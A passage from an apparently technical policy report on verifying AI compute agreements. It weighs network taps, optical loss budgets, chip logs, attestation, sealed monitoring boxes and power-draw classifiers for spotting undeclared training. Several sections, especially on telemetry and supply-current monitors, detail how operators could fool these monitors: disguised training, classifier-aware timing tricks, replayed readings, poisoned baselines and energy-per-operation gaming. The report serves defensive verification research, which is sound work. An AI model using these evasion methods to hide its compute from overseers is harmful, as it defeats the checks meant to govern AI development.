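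It is also hard to find the right numbers to compare, even with labels. GPUs often add up their gradients in a ring, in which each participant receives a partial sum from its neighbour, adds its own gradients and passes the result on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a tap on the ring records these partial sums, which are not slices of any tensor in the declared program. To check a sum to which 50 pods have contributed, the auditor has to repeat the work of all 50 for that step. Recordings from the first hop contain only one pod's gradients and take much less computation to check, but in a ring of 100 pods they make up about 0.5% of the traffic.

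The order of the bytes on the link also depends on the settings of NVIDIA's communication library. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the translation between bytes and tensors as an open problem. They suggest a modified library with a documented format, a small program that gives the tap a standardised copy of each transfer, or an official "verifiable" mode from NVIDIA.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed for auditing, shows how to make the sums repeatable. Its replay program works through each GPU's share of a step in turn, adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did, and then updates the weights. Because the GPUs don't have to run side by side, the auditor can use fewer of them and take longer. But the original run needed special routines to add the gradients in a fixed order, so operators would have to change their training software in advance.

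### How much a hidden job could send

The figure of about 30,000 illicit transfers for a 95% chance of capture holds only if the sampler scatters its recordings widely. At a rate of 0.01%, it can record each fibre for 8.6 seconds a day. If it recorded those seconds in one stretch, it would have about a 1 in 7,400 chance of catching a three-second transfer. With recordings of a tenth of a millisecond scattered over the day, the chance would be 95%.

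The following own calculations treat the amount of data that fits into one recording as a separate transfer:

| Length of a recording | Recordings per fibre per day | Hidden data sent before capture is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 86,400 | 150 gigabytes |
| 1 millisecond | 8,640 | 1.5 terabytes |
| 10 milliseconds | 864 | 15 terabytes |
| 1 second | about 9 | 1,500 terabytes |

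Short recordings are therefore far better for the same amount of storage, but they need a fast selector. To serve 256 fibres, the selector would have to switch 256 times a second in the first case and fewer than three times in the third. Selectors that steer light with moving mirrors can take milliseconds to settle, so they may be too slow for the first case. Cankaya lists better ways of sampling light as an area for research.

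Even 10-millisecond recordings would quickly capture ordinary training across pods. Training a trillion-parameter model with one-byte gradients sends at least a terabyte per step, so 15 steps would be enough. If the operator used Covenant-72B's compressed exchanges, each pod would send 27 gigabytes every five minutes. Capture would then be 95% likely after about two days with one sending pod, or in under five hours with ten. The sampler can therefore record training that is hard to prevent with bandwidth caps.

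Recognising the hidden transfer is harder. If each recording covers 10 milliseconds, the 780-pod site would produce about 170 million a day, of which about 16 would come from ten pods training secretly in this compressed way. An auditor that re-ran 10,000 randomly chosen recordings a year would have about a 0.1% chance of picking any of the secret training (own calculations). Low-communication training uses a lot of computing and little bandwidth, so a sample weighted by traffic is poorly suited to finding it.

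It would be better to choose a pod and a moment at random and then examine the nearest recordings. The ten pods are 1.3% of the site, so one check in 78 would land on one of them. If the operator had declared that the pod was only for inference, and each pod held a complete serving unit, heavy traffic to other pods would be suspicious however it was labelled. Software could check every recording for such traffic without re-running anything.

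A pod declared for training is harder to judge because heavy traffic is normal there. The operator might resend gradients saved from an earlier genuine run while the GPUs did something else. Baker and colleagues suggest a general defence against such reuse, making a job's results depend on a value that the auditor supplies during the run. Saved gradients would then fail the comparison.

### Hashing the compute network too

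Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using taps to hash all the traffic between servers during training, rather than storing all of it or only a sample. The operator recomputes the original traffic on request. To make this possible, the operator saves the weights after every step for a limited time. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.

A complete record also lets the auditor count training steps. In ordinary training each step ends with an exchange of gradients, so an operator that declared 100,000 steps and ran 120,000 would leave too many exchanges in the record. A 0.01% sample can't provide that count. The tap also wouldn't have to store any tensors, which removes the sampler's largest running cost.

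But the design depends on re-runs matching the original work bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the standard library gave repeatable sums between servers at every size they tried, but they tested only two servers. The order of addition can vary more at a site with thousands. Their design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months.

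The taps may also be expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the traffic between servers on a modern cluster at several hundred gigabytes a second, but the reference pod alone can send 12,800 gigabytes a second to other pods. At the prices Cankaya uses for storage taps, taps that could hash this peak traffic would cost about $0.6 million to $1.1 million per pod, or 5% to 9% of the pod's price (own calculation). This is above Cankaya's 5% ceiling for all monitoring, although taps sized for average traffic could be cheaper.

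### What backend evidence adds to edge records

Backend taps are most useful against a large training run that the operator keeps inside the building. To hide the run, the operator would have to disguise the gradients it sends between pods, any data it reads from storage and any checkpoints it saves there, and do so successfully every day for months.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about evidence from this far up the network. They expect taps between servers or at higher levels to be easier to build than taps on single chips, but think such taps may serve better as a supplement to re-running than as an independent guarantee. They also call it "an unsolved problem" to establish from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

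Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with simple verification hardware in each data centre and a separate, mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, the pods will need to exchange less data, and the sampler will take longer to capture any of it. Neither report is fully independent of Cankaya's estimates, since Baker contributed substantially to the research note and Aaron Scher, one of Harack's co-authors, commented on it.

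The auditor could also check the direction of traffic instead of its content. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a model split between two groups of chips, one holding the early layers and the other the later ones. The network would let data flow only from the first group to the second, except for each new token, which has to return to the first layers before the model can produce the next. Inference can run under this restriction, but training has to send gradients back. The proposal would probably need custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could fool it.

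None of these methods covers work that stays inside one pod, and this gap is far bigger in Google's huge pods than in the reference pod. At 34% of peak speed, the reference pod's 256 GPUs could perform about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year (own calculation). That is about a fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the revoked US order required a report, but it is enough to train a smaller model or modify a large one already in the pod. A pod could also run a secret copy of a declared model without sending anything to other pods.

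## Traffic inside pods and racks

To see work that never leaves a pod, an auditor has to tap links inside the pod. This gets harder closer to the GPU. The optical links have less light to spare for a tap, then copper replaces fibre, and the GPUs wait for each transfer, so a tap that adds delay would slow the work.

### How much light a link can spare

A splitter takes some of the light away from the receiver at the other end of the fibre. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which losing 3 dB means losing half the light and losing 0.5 dB means losing about a tenth. The splitter's loss adds to the losses from the fibre, connectors and splices, and the link becomes unreliable if the total exceeds the loss budget, which is the most loss the receiver can tolerate.

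The budget depends on the type of fibre. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, so light can take only one path and the signal stays sharp over hundreds of metres. Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres and works with cheaper lasers, but the signal blurs after 50 to 100 metres. Links between pods are usually single-mode, while many of the shorter links inside pods are multimode.

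A Cisco data sheet updated in September 2026 allows a loss of 3 dB for a common 400-gigabit single-mode transceiver and 1.9 dB for its multimode counterpart. Cankaya assumes that each connector loses 0.35 dB, so the four connectors in a link through two patch panels use up 1.4 dB before anyone adds a tap. Fifty metres of fibre adds a loss of 0.02 dB if single-mode or 0.15 dB if multimode.

A 90/10 splitter passes 90% of the light to the receiver and 10% to the auditor. Giving up a tenth of the light costs 0.46 dB, and imperfections and splices can add 0.3 dB, for a total of 0.76 dB. A 95/5 splitter costs 0.52 dB in all. The following own calculations show how much of the budget remains on a 50-metre link:

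| Link | Without a tap | With a 90/10 splitter | With a 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode, two connectors | 2.28 dB | 1.52 dB | 1.76 dB |
| Single-mode, four connectors | 1.58 dB | 0.82 dB | 1.06 dB |
| Multimode, two connectors | 1.05 dB | 0.29 dB | 0.53 dB |
| Multimode, four connectors | 0.35 dB | −0.41 dB | −0.17 dB |

Cankaya regards a remaining margin below 0.5 dB as infeasible and one below 1.5 dB as marginal, and concludes that single-mode links can take either splitter. Multimode links can take only the 95/5 splitter, and only with direct cabling. The table supports this, but it also puts the single-mode link with patch panels in the marginal range. Another single-mode transceiver in Cisco's range tolerates 4 dB, which would lift that link above 1.5 dB with either splitter. That transceiver also sends all its data down one fibre in each direction. The 3 dB type spreads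 the data over four, so an auditor would have to tap all four and reassemble the stream.

The 95/5 splitter takes less light from the live link than the 90/10 but gives the auditor only half as much. By Cankaya's figures, the auditor would get 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts from a 90/10 splitter and 0.05 to 0.1 from a 95/5. A good simple receiver needs about 0.11 milliwatts at current speeds, and a more sensitive type already in mass production needs about 0.06.

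These figures leave out the optical selector that the proposed sampler between pods needs. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's optical switches typically lose up to 2 dB, or 37% of the light. If the selector lost as much, a 95/5 splitter would usually deliver too little light even for the sensitive receiver (own calculation). The auditor could add an amplifier, which costs hundreds to thousands of dollars but is affordable because the sampler reads only one link at a time. At the next doubling of speed, the best simple receiver Cankaya found needs 0.33 milliwatts, so either splitter would need an amplifier. No suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength that multimode links use.

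### What a small loss does to a large fleet

A margin that looks adequate for one link may be too small for some of the links in a large data centre, where connectors get dirty and lasers age. John, He and colleagues warn in *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* that a single failed link does more damage as more processors train together. Cankaya cites their measurements of one type of transceiver, where the weakest links received less than 0.16 milliwatts at their daily low. Cankaya infers from the wide spread in these measurements that an extra loss of even 0.5 dB would measurably raise the failure rate.

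The inference is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many more links would fail. The reference site has about 200,000 links between pods. If splitters caused one extra interruption a year on one link in a hundred, the site would have five or six more interruptions a day (own calculation), on top of the roughly 96 unexpected failures a day that Cankaya and colleagues expect at a site of this size. A pilot with a few thousand tapped links could measure the effect within months.

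### Paying for optics that can take a tap

If multimode links leave too little light for a tap, the operator can replace their transceivers and fibre with single-mode ones. This is necessary at only one level of the network, because traffic that crosses several levels needs only one tap. Cankaya estimates that this adds about 0.1% to the site's total cost if the buyer specifies single-mode optics from the start (about $9 million for the $9.3 billion reference site), and about 1% as a retrofit (about $93 million).

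The retrofit figure fits Cankaya's parts prices. A pod needs 512 new transceivers at $585 a pair, so the parts cost about $150,000, or 1.2% of the pod's price (own calculation). Adding the sampler brings the total to about 1.5%, the top of Cankaya's range for taps on the optical part of the compute network.

Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. A retrofit for 100 million H100-equivalents, the stock that Epoch AI expects in 2027, would need about 200 million transceivers. Cankaya cites a forecast that 71 million transceivers of the two fastest types will be sold in 2026. New equipment will need fewer transceivers replaced, since manufacturers are moving to single-mode fibre for their own reasons.

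Optics built into the switch would make later changes harder. An operator can easily swap an ordinary transceiver because it unplugs, but NVIDIA's latest Ethernet switches, which connect racks into groups of eight, have the optics in the same package as the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The auditor can still put a splitter on the fibres that leave the switch, but if the optical margin is too small for the splitter, the operator may have to replace the whole switch.

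Meta has been testing such optics. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that Meta's Drew Alduino named reliability, ease of repair and total cost as the main barriers to adoption. In Meta's tests, the built-in optics ran about five times as long between failures as pluggable ones. But Alduino cautioned that interruptions matter more than broken parts, because even a brief link reset can disrupt AI training. An auditor's pilot should therefore count interruptions as well as failed links.

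### Copper inside the rack

Splitters do not work on copper. At the newest speeds, a copper link can lose up to 45 dB, which leaves about 1/30,000 of the signal's power. The receiver needs elaborate signal processing to recover the data, and a tap would need it too.

The racks now on sale use copper for their fastest links. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The copper in its NVL72 rack can carry 260 terabytes a second, ten times the peak traffic between the reference pod and all other pods.

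One such rack has enough memory and speed for a substantial secret training run. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) needs about 11 terabytes plus working space. Cankaya puts the rack's GPU memory at about 21 terabytes. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputer hardware, lists its training speed as 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> eight-bit operations a second. At 34% of that speed, the rack could perform 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year (own calculation). This is nearly five times what the reference pod's 256 GPUs could perform, though the rack's operations are at lower numerical precision.

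In April 2026 Cankaya worried that a still larger system, the NVL576, could pretrain a frontier model of that time inside a single rack. But in a March review, the research firm SemiAnalysis had already described the NVL576 as eight racks, with copper links inside each and optical links between them, to be built in small numbers for testing (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2026, *Nvidia*). NVIDIA also plans a 144-GPU copper rack called Kyber, but SemiAnalysis expects it only in 2028 because of problems with its main circuit board (James 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). The 72-GPU rack may therefore remain NVIDIA's largest all-copper unit for another year or more.

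Some changes send more traffic out of the rack. NVIDIA plans to use separate racks of chips designed by Groq for part of text generation. Patel and colleagues explain that in each layer of the model, the GPUs would send intermediate results to the Groq chips over Ethernet and receive results back. An auditor could tap these links with splitters if they are optical.

### Two-way fibre in Google's pods

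Google's TPU pods use optical links, but these have little margin for adding a splitter. In the TPU v4 pods that Liu and colleagues describe, electrical links connect the 64 chips in each rack, and optical links join 64 racks into a pod of 4,096 chips. Each fibre carries light in both directions at once. A circulator at each end separates outgoing from incoming light, and an optical switch between them uses tiny mirrors to direct light from one rack to another. The circulators and the switch use up part of the loss budget. Two-way links are also sensitive to reflections, which travel back along the fibre and reach the receiver as noise, and a splitter could add more reflections.

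Cankaya considers such links particularly hard to tap passively. But Liu and colleagues found error rates of about a hundredth of the permitted limit on each of about 6,000 receiving ports in a working pod, so a splitter that diverts very little light might still work. Ordinary one-way transceivers would be easier to tap, but they would need twice as many ports on the optical switches, cancelling the main saving of Google's design. Faster transceivers could offset the increase in ports by carrying the same data over fewer links.

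The TPU v4 pod performs slightly more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, about the same as one Vera Rubin rack. Newer pods have more than twice as many chips, and each chip is faster, so much more work could stay inside a newer pod than inside an NVIDIA rack.

The positions of the mirrors might also be useful evidence. Google's software sets them to give each job its own physically separate group of racks. An auditor with an independent record of the positions would know how many chips could have worked together, but not what they did. An agreement could then limit the size of the groups that the operator declares for inference.

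### A modified switch or a retimer

Cankaya describes two ways to tap copper links. The first is to change the switch chips inside the rack. These chips already handle the data as clean digital bits, so a designer could add an output that copies a random sample without delaying live traffic. The extra circuits would take little space on the chip. A Vera Rubin rack has only nine of these switches, and they carry all the traffic between its GPUs.

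However, only the switch's manufacturer can make this change. For NVIDIA racks, the auditor would have to persuade NVIDIA to design a new chip and the operator to install it. Both sides would then depend on a complex chip from an American company, which is a poor basis for an agreement between the United States and China. The auditor would worry that the chip left some traffic out of the sample, and the operator would worry that it copied more than agreed.

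The second option is a retimer, a chip that receives a weakened signal, reconstructs it and sends it on. A retimer in a copper link could also send the auditor a copy. NVIDIA would not need to redesign its switch, but a retimer manufacturer would have to add an output for the copy. A similar device might fit between an optical transceiver and its socket, so the operator would not have to replace multimode optics.

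Lockwood puts the number of copper cables in an NVL72 rack at about 5,000, so covering a whole rack would take many retimers. Each one would use power and could fail. The Kyber rack replaces the cables with a circuit board, so its retimers would have to go on the boards that plug into that circuit board.

Cankaya expects either tap to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of work before manufacturing can begin. Baker and colleagues also think that the strongest forms of network tap would need newly designed hardware next to the chips. Even at a sampling rate of 0.01%, one Vera Rubin rack would produce 2.2 petabytes of recordings a day (own calculation), so the auditor would have to sample much less.

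### Why nanoseconds count

Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each, and those for the newest links will probably add more. A gateway at the edge may add a much longer delay, 10 milliseconds or more, but only once on the way in and once on the way out. Inside the rack, GPUs exchange intermediate results in every layer of the model and often cannot continue until these arrive.

In many current models, each layer sends every token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and then collects the results. A model with 61 layers, such as DeepSeek-V3, therefore makes about 120 exchanges for each token it generates. If every exchange passes through one retimer on the way to the switch and another on the way out, the retimers add about 14 microseconds per token, which no user would notice. A buffer on the same path that delayed each exchange by 10 milliseconds would add 1.2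 seconds per token and make the service unusable (own calculations).

Retimers could still slow some jobs noticeably. If 72 GPUs add up their results in a ring, each exchange takes 142 steps, and the delay grows to 2 milliseconds per token. At 30 milliseconds per token, the rack would be 7% slower. The operator would in effect lose 7% of its GPUs, which is more than the 5% of hardware cost that Cankaya allows for all monitoring. Software can hide some of the delay by doing other work while it waits, so only tests on real jobs can show the actual loss. Google's engineers evidently care about delays as small as a single retimer's. The error-correcting code that Liu and colleagues developed for TPU links adds less than 20 nanoseconds, a third of what one retimer adds.

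### When the internal links are encrypted

Even a perfect tap would be of limited use if the auditor could not decrypt the traffic it copied. In April 2026, Cankaya found that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's Instinct GPUs did not encrypt the links between processors. NVIDIA is the exception, but Cankaya expected its encryption to slow training until at least the Rubin generation, which is now on sale.

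As at the edge, encryption is a minor obstacle if the operator's own servers hold the keys, because the operator can supply them after the session ends. The operator then has to store many keys securely, and losing one would make the matching recordings unreadable.

Secure hardware that hides the keys from the operator is a much bigger obstacle. Cloud providers offer such hardware to customers who don't want the provider to see their data. Once the session is over, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover the keys. The two sides then have to choose who bears the cost:

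- The operator can switch off encryption on the tapped links, which removes the customers' protection against the operator.
- The auditor can accept checks that run inside the secure hardware, but must then trust its manufacturer.
- An active tap can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which adds complexity and delay.

Cankaya argues that taps can replace much of the protection lost under the first option, because the edge records would show if an operator sent customers' data out of the building. The taps would not stop the operator from reading the data inside, and customers would learn of a theft only after it had happened. A bank or hospital might not accept these limits, but they would matter less to a company that trains its own models in its own data centre, since it has no outside customers to protect.

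### Whether the deeper taps are worth buying

Taps on the optical links inside pods could cost up to 1.5% of the site's price, or $140 million at the reference site, compared with less than $1 million for the edge taps. They would catch a training run spread over several racks of one pod, but would miss the growing share of traffic that stays on copper.

The alternative is to accept the blind spot and rely on edge and storage records. Cankaya considers the loss of security limited, because those records still show the job's instructions, data and results. That argument is strong for a service secretly run for outside users, because it has to keep sending out answers. It is weaker for a training run that creates its own data and leaves the finished model inside the building, or for extra work by a declared model that is already in memory.

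The blind spot also matters less if the agreement sets a higher limit. One Vera Rubin rack would need almost eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only about nine months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> and four weeks to reach 10<sup>24</sup> (own calculations). An operator who wanted to finish sooner would have to combine several racks, which would exchange data over links that are easier to tap. An auditor enforcing a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> can therefore probably leave the copper in NVIDIA's racks untapped, unless the operator can combine results from many racks with very little communication. For Google's largest pods, or for a much lower limit, the auditor would need copper taps, new optics or evidence from the servers and chips.

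For new data centres, the 0.1% premium for single-mode optics is worth paying even if nobody plans to install taps yet, because adding that option later would cost ten times as much. A retrofit is harder to justify. It could use up the whole 1% that Cankaya would ideally spend on monitoring and still leave the traffic inside the racks unmonitored.

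## Evidence from individual servers and GPUs

Traffic from a secret job inside one rack doesn't pass through an optical splitter, and a job on a single GPU doesn't even use the copper links around it. To detect such jobs, an auditor needs evidence from the machine that ran them. Inspectors can also use this evidence to identify which server to open, whereas a tap on a pod's outgoing links can only identify the pod.

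Some of the evidence comes from the chip and some from equipment the auditor attaches. A chip can record exactly which program ran on which data, but the operator owns the chip and may have altered it. The operator has less control over a sensor on the power cable, but the auditor has to infer the program from the current the chip draws.

### Logs that the chip keeps

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that a chip's firmware, its built-in software, should occasionally hash the model weights in memory and store the hash on the chip. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips. For each hash, the operator would have to present the record of a training run that produced exactly those weights at some step. Hashes left by a secret run would match no declared run.

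The sample can be small because a large run leaves hashes on every chip it uses. If a secret run used 1% of the 200,000 GPUs at the reference site, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The logs are also small, because one 32-byte hash an hour adds up to 280 kilobytes a year (own calculations).

The scheme fails if the operator can install firmware that skips the secret job or writes false hashes. The operator might also store the weights in scrambled form, and Baker and colleagues list recognizing disguised weights among the unsolved problems of on-chip evidence.

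They propose a more ambitious kind of log, in which the chip signs a certificate for each piece of work. A certificate might record that a model came from particular code and data, or that a text came from a particular model and prompt. The auditor could then check the declared work (subgoal 1.A) directly. The certificates would also reveal undeclared work (2.A) if the operator could neither delete them nor prevent the chip from issuing them.

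### Ordinary telemetry

Data centres can already use NVIDIA's management library to record a GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Taking these readings once a second puts no measurable load on the job. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine such readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without seeing the model, the data or the code. Rahman and Tajdari note that a more detailed NVIDIA profiling tool, which another project used for monitoring, makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

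The method works partly because training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Running the model takes a forward pass, which produces the answer. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

The classifier's false-positive rate was about 3%, so if all 200,000 GPUs at the reference site were doing permitted inference, the classifier would flag about 6,000 of them in any 30-second window (own calculation). The auditor could wait for repeated flags, but a permitted job that resembles training may keep triggering them for hours.

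Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier by disguising training. They paused the training at intervals, made it resemble cryptocurrency mining, and mixed training steps into ordinary inference. After retraining, the classifier detected most disguises it had not seen before, including those that spread training over several GPUs, where it detected at least 99.6% of the work.

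In the last round, the evader had access to the classifier. One trick was to train only while a copy of the classifier gave a low probability of training. Another was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window was mostly training. Some of these attempts escaped detection 94% of the time. Even after retraining on similar tricks, the classifier caught only 43% to 87% of the tricks it had not seen.

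But an operator with full control of the machine can still falsify the readings, for example by replaying old ones from a permitted job, and a better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the monitoring program needs a tamper-resistant path to the readings, signatures that prevent replay, and proof that the program is genuine. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding page for a follow-up project, names NVIDIA's software libraries and the operating system as places where an evader could insert false readings.

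Like billing records, telemetry is therefore most useful to a cloud provider monitoring its customers. It can also support a declaration. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a test fitted only to power readings from Llama training rated Qwen training as similar and inference as less similar. But an operator could forge those readings just as easily.

### Chips that attest to their own software

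Secure boot is the usual defence against false logs. A chip with secure boot runs only system software that an approved party has signed. The chip also holds a private key that the operator cannot read, and uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running. If the approved software logs every job, the auditor can trust the logs even though the operator owns the chip.

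Confidential Computing adds encryption, so the auditor can test a model without seeing its weights and without the operator seeing the test questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined.

The slowdown depends on how much the chip has to do besides signing. *ShadowScope* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 4.6% for a design that adds small checks to the GPU's circuits and compares running programs with a trusted reference. Attestation doesn't need this continuous comparison, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much attestation would slow a GPU. At the reference site, a 4.6% slowdown would mean losing the work of about 8,800 GPUs (own calculation), nearly all of the 5% that Cankaya allows for monitoring. Signing one certificate per job should slow the GPUs far less, but Confidential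 Computing also encrypts data between GPUs, which can slow training.

A signed log can be trusted only if the key and the approved software are secure. An operator that extracted the key could sign false logs. Parts other than the chip must also be secure. The setup guide from Lenovo Press lists tested versions of the main processor, two operating systems, the GPU firmware and NVIDIA's software for a single server model, and a flaw in one of these might be enough to make the log unreliable.

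Such security hardware has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related Intel and AMD products. Software updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the circuits themselves may require replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

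Commercial products are also designed to resist a weaker attacker than an audit between states could face. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its Confidential Computing covers. In an audit between states, the operator could practise such attacks on spare chips. The same paper looks for ways to estimate how hard a GPU is working from timing and memory behaviour, without trusting the GPU's own telemetry. That would remove one source of false readings, but the timed tasks would still have to run on the operator's hardware.

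Attestation also depends on who approves the software and the factory. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that signals about vendors and supply chains make sense for cloud operators because they control both. China does not control the vendor or supply chain for an NVIDIA chip, nor does the United States for a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues think the auditor may be able to take over approval from the manufacturer, but the auditor would still need to know that the factory had built the chip as designed.

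### A separate processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, move the trusted functions to a separate processor next to the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a design in which this processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared workload and control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. If somebody tries to open the tamper-responding enclosure that protects the equipment, it may destroy the chip.

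A separate processor can be simpler than a GPU and come from a different supply chain, and engineers don't have to trade its security against the speed of AI work. Where they attach it determines what GPU activity it can monitor. A monitor on the GPU's network connection captures only what the GPU sends and receives, while one that reads memory can examine work that never leaves the chip.

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a monitoring device in under two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. Manufacturing and installation would take longer, because precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, or millions of devices. One device per rack would be much easier to supply but would leave larger margins of error.

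Enclosures that only show signs of tampering are less ambitious, but inspectors have to look at them. If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen servers and found no tampering, they could conclude with about 95% confidence that no more than 250 of the reference site's 25,000 eight-GPU servers had been tampered with (own calculation, using the 3/*n* rule). This assumes that they can recognise every method of opening the box.

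Repairs would be a constant difficulty. If a third of the site's roughly 96 unexpected failures a day required a technician to open a server, somebody would have to supervise about 32 repairs a day and reseal the enclosures afterwards (own calculation). An enclosure designed to destroy its contents when tampered with would also need a safe way to let authorised technicians in, which an attacker could try to copy.

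Such a box could also be designed to run only with a regularly renewed licence from the auditor. Unlike a sensor, a licence requirement would limit what an operator could do with chips in a hidden data centre (subgoal 2.B). But it would also let one state switch off another's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. In another version, a few of the operator's own chips would issue the licences while the auditor watched. The auditor could then see which chips were active but not block their use.

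### Current from a clamp around the cable

A current sensor fits around a GPU's power cable without any change to the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

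Training stands out mainly through the optimizer update, the moment when the GPU changes the weights. The update depends on memory speed more than on arithmetic, so power briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways. They split the update into pieces, slowed the work down, mixed in decoy inference, and trained only a small set of LoRA weights amid decoy inference ("diluted LoRA"). The table gives the ranges for how often the classifier still recognised training:

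| Disguise | Classifier trained only on undisguised work | Classifier trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Update in pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slower work | 74–92% | 100% |
| Decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra test for the power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full-model training. At the largest loss, a cheater would need about three times as many GPU-hours (own calculation), which gives an auditor more time to catch it. However, the researchers designed the extra test after seeing how diluted LoRA worked, and an operator could look for another disguise that avoids the dip.

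In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the auditor records the current drawn by the operator's GPU during permitted work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The auditor therefore doesn't need to anticipate how other work might be disguised. In a test on one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, although it had learned only from inference and idle time. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically after three seconds.

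The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and the GPU was idle for most of that time. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour (own calculation), so a large site would need a far lower rate or a second automatic test. The false-alarm rate during inference is very uncertain because the test included less than half an hour of it.

An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. This hid training that shared the GPU with inference, and the monitor's behavior during permitted work didn't reveal the tampering, because it stayed quiet. A test with obvious training would not have revealed it either, because the monitor still detected over 99% of such training. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with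 training that is hard to detect.

An operator that serves many models would have to supply recordings of all of them. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters and did not try diluted LoRA. Both current studies used a single H200 that Amodo hosts, so they provide little evidence about other chips.

A power meter for a whole building needs far less equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second and tracks the roughly one-second cycle of computing and exchanging gradients. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Varying the amount of work in each step hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In small experiments,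 this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

A building-level power meter suits a large training run that dominates the building's power use. It cannot show which GPU was responsible, and a secret job on one rack would make up a tiny share of the signal. Other periodic work could also look like training. All the power readings in the study came from a model of a data centre.

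### How much work a power meter can miss

A meter can also help limit the amount of hidden work, because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the operation that used the most energy and 0.8 for the one that used the least. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values that the GPU multiplied also changed the energy per operation almost twofold.

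An operator could exploit this by choosing values that make the declared work cheap, letting the auditor assume that it was expensive, and spending the saved energy on hidden work. For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter could not exclude is the smaller of

*h*(2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*).

Here *h* is the share of the GPU's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden one uses at least 0.51. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the GPU uses for other purposes. The second expression is the remaining capacity, doubled because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

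The worst case is where the two are equal, at *h* = 0.42. The GPU then spends 42% of its time on declared work and 58% on hidden work at double speed, so the hidden work amounts to 1.16 times the GPU's normal 16-bit capacity. This assumes the operator can achieve every favourable condition at once. A schedule the researchers constructed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity.

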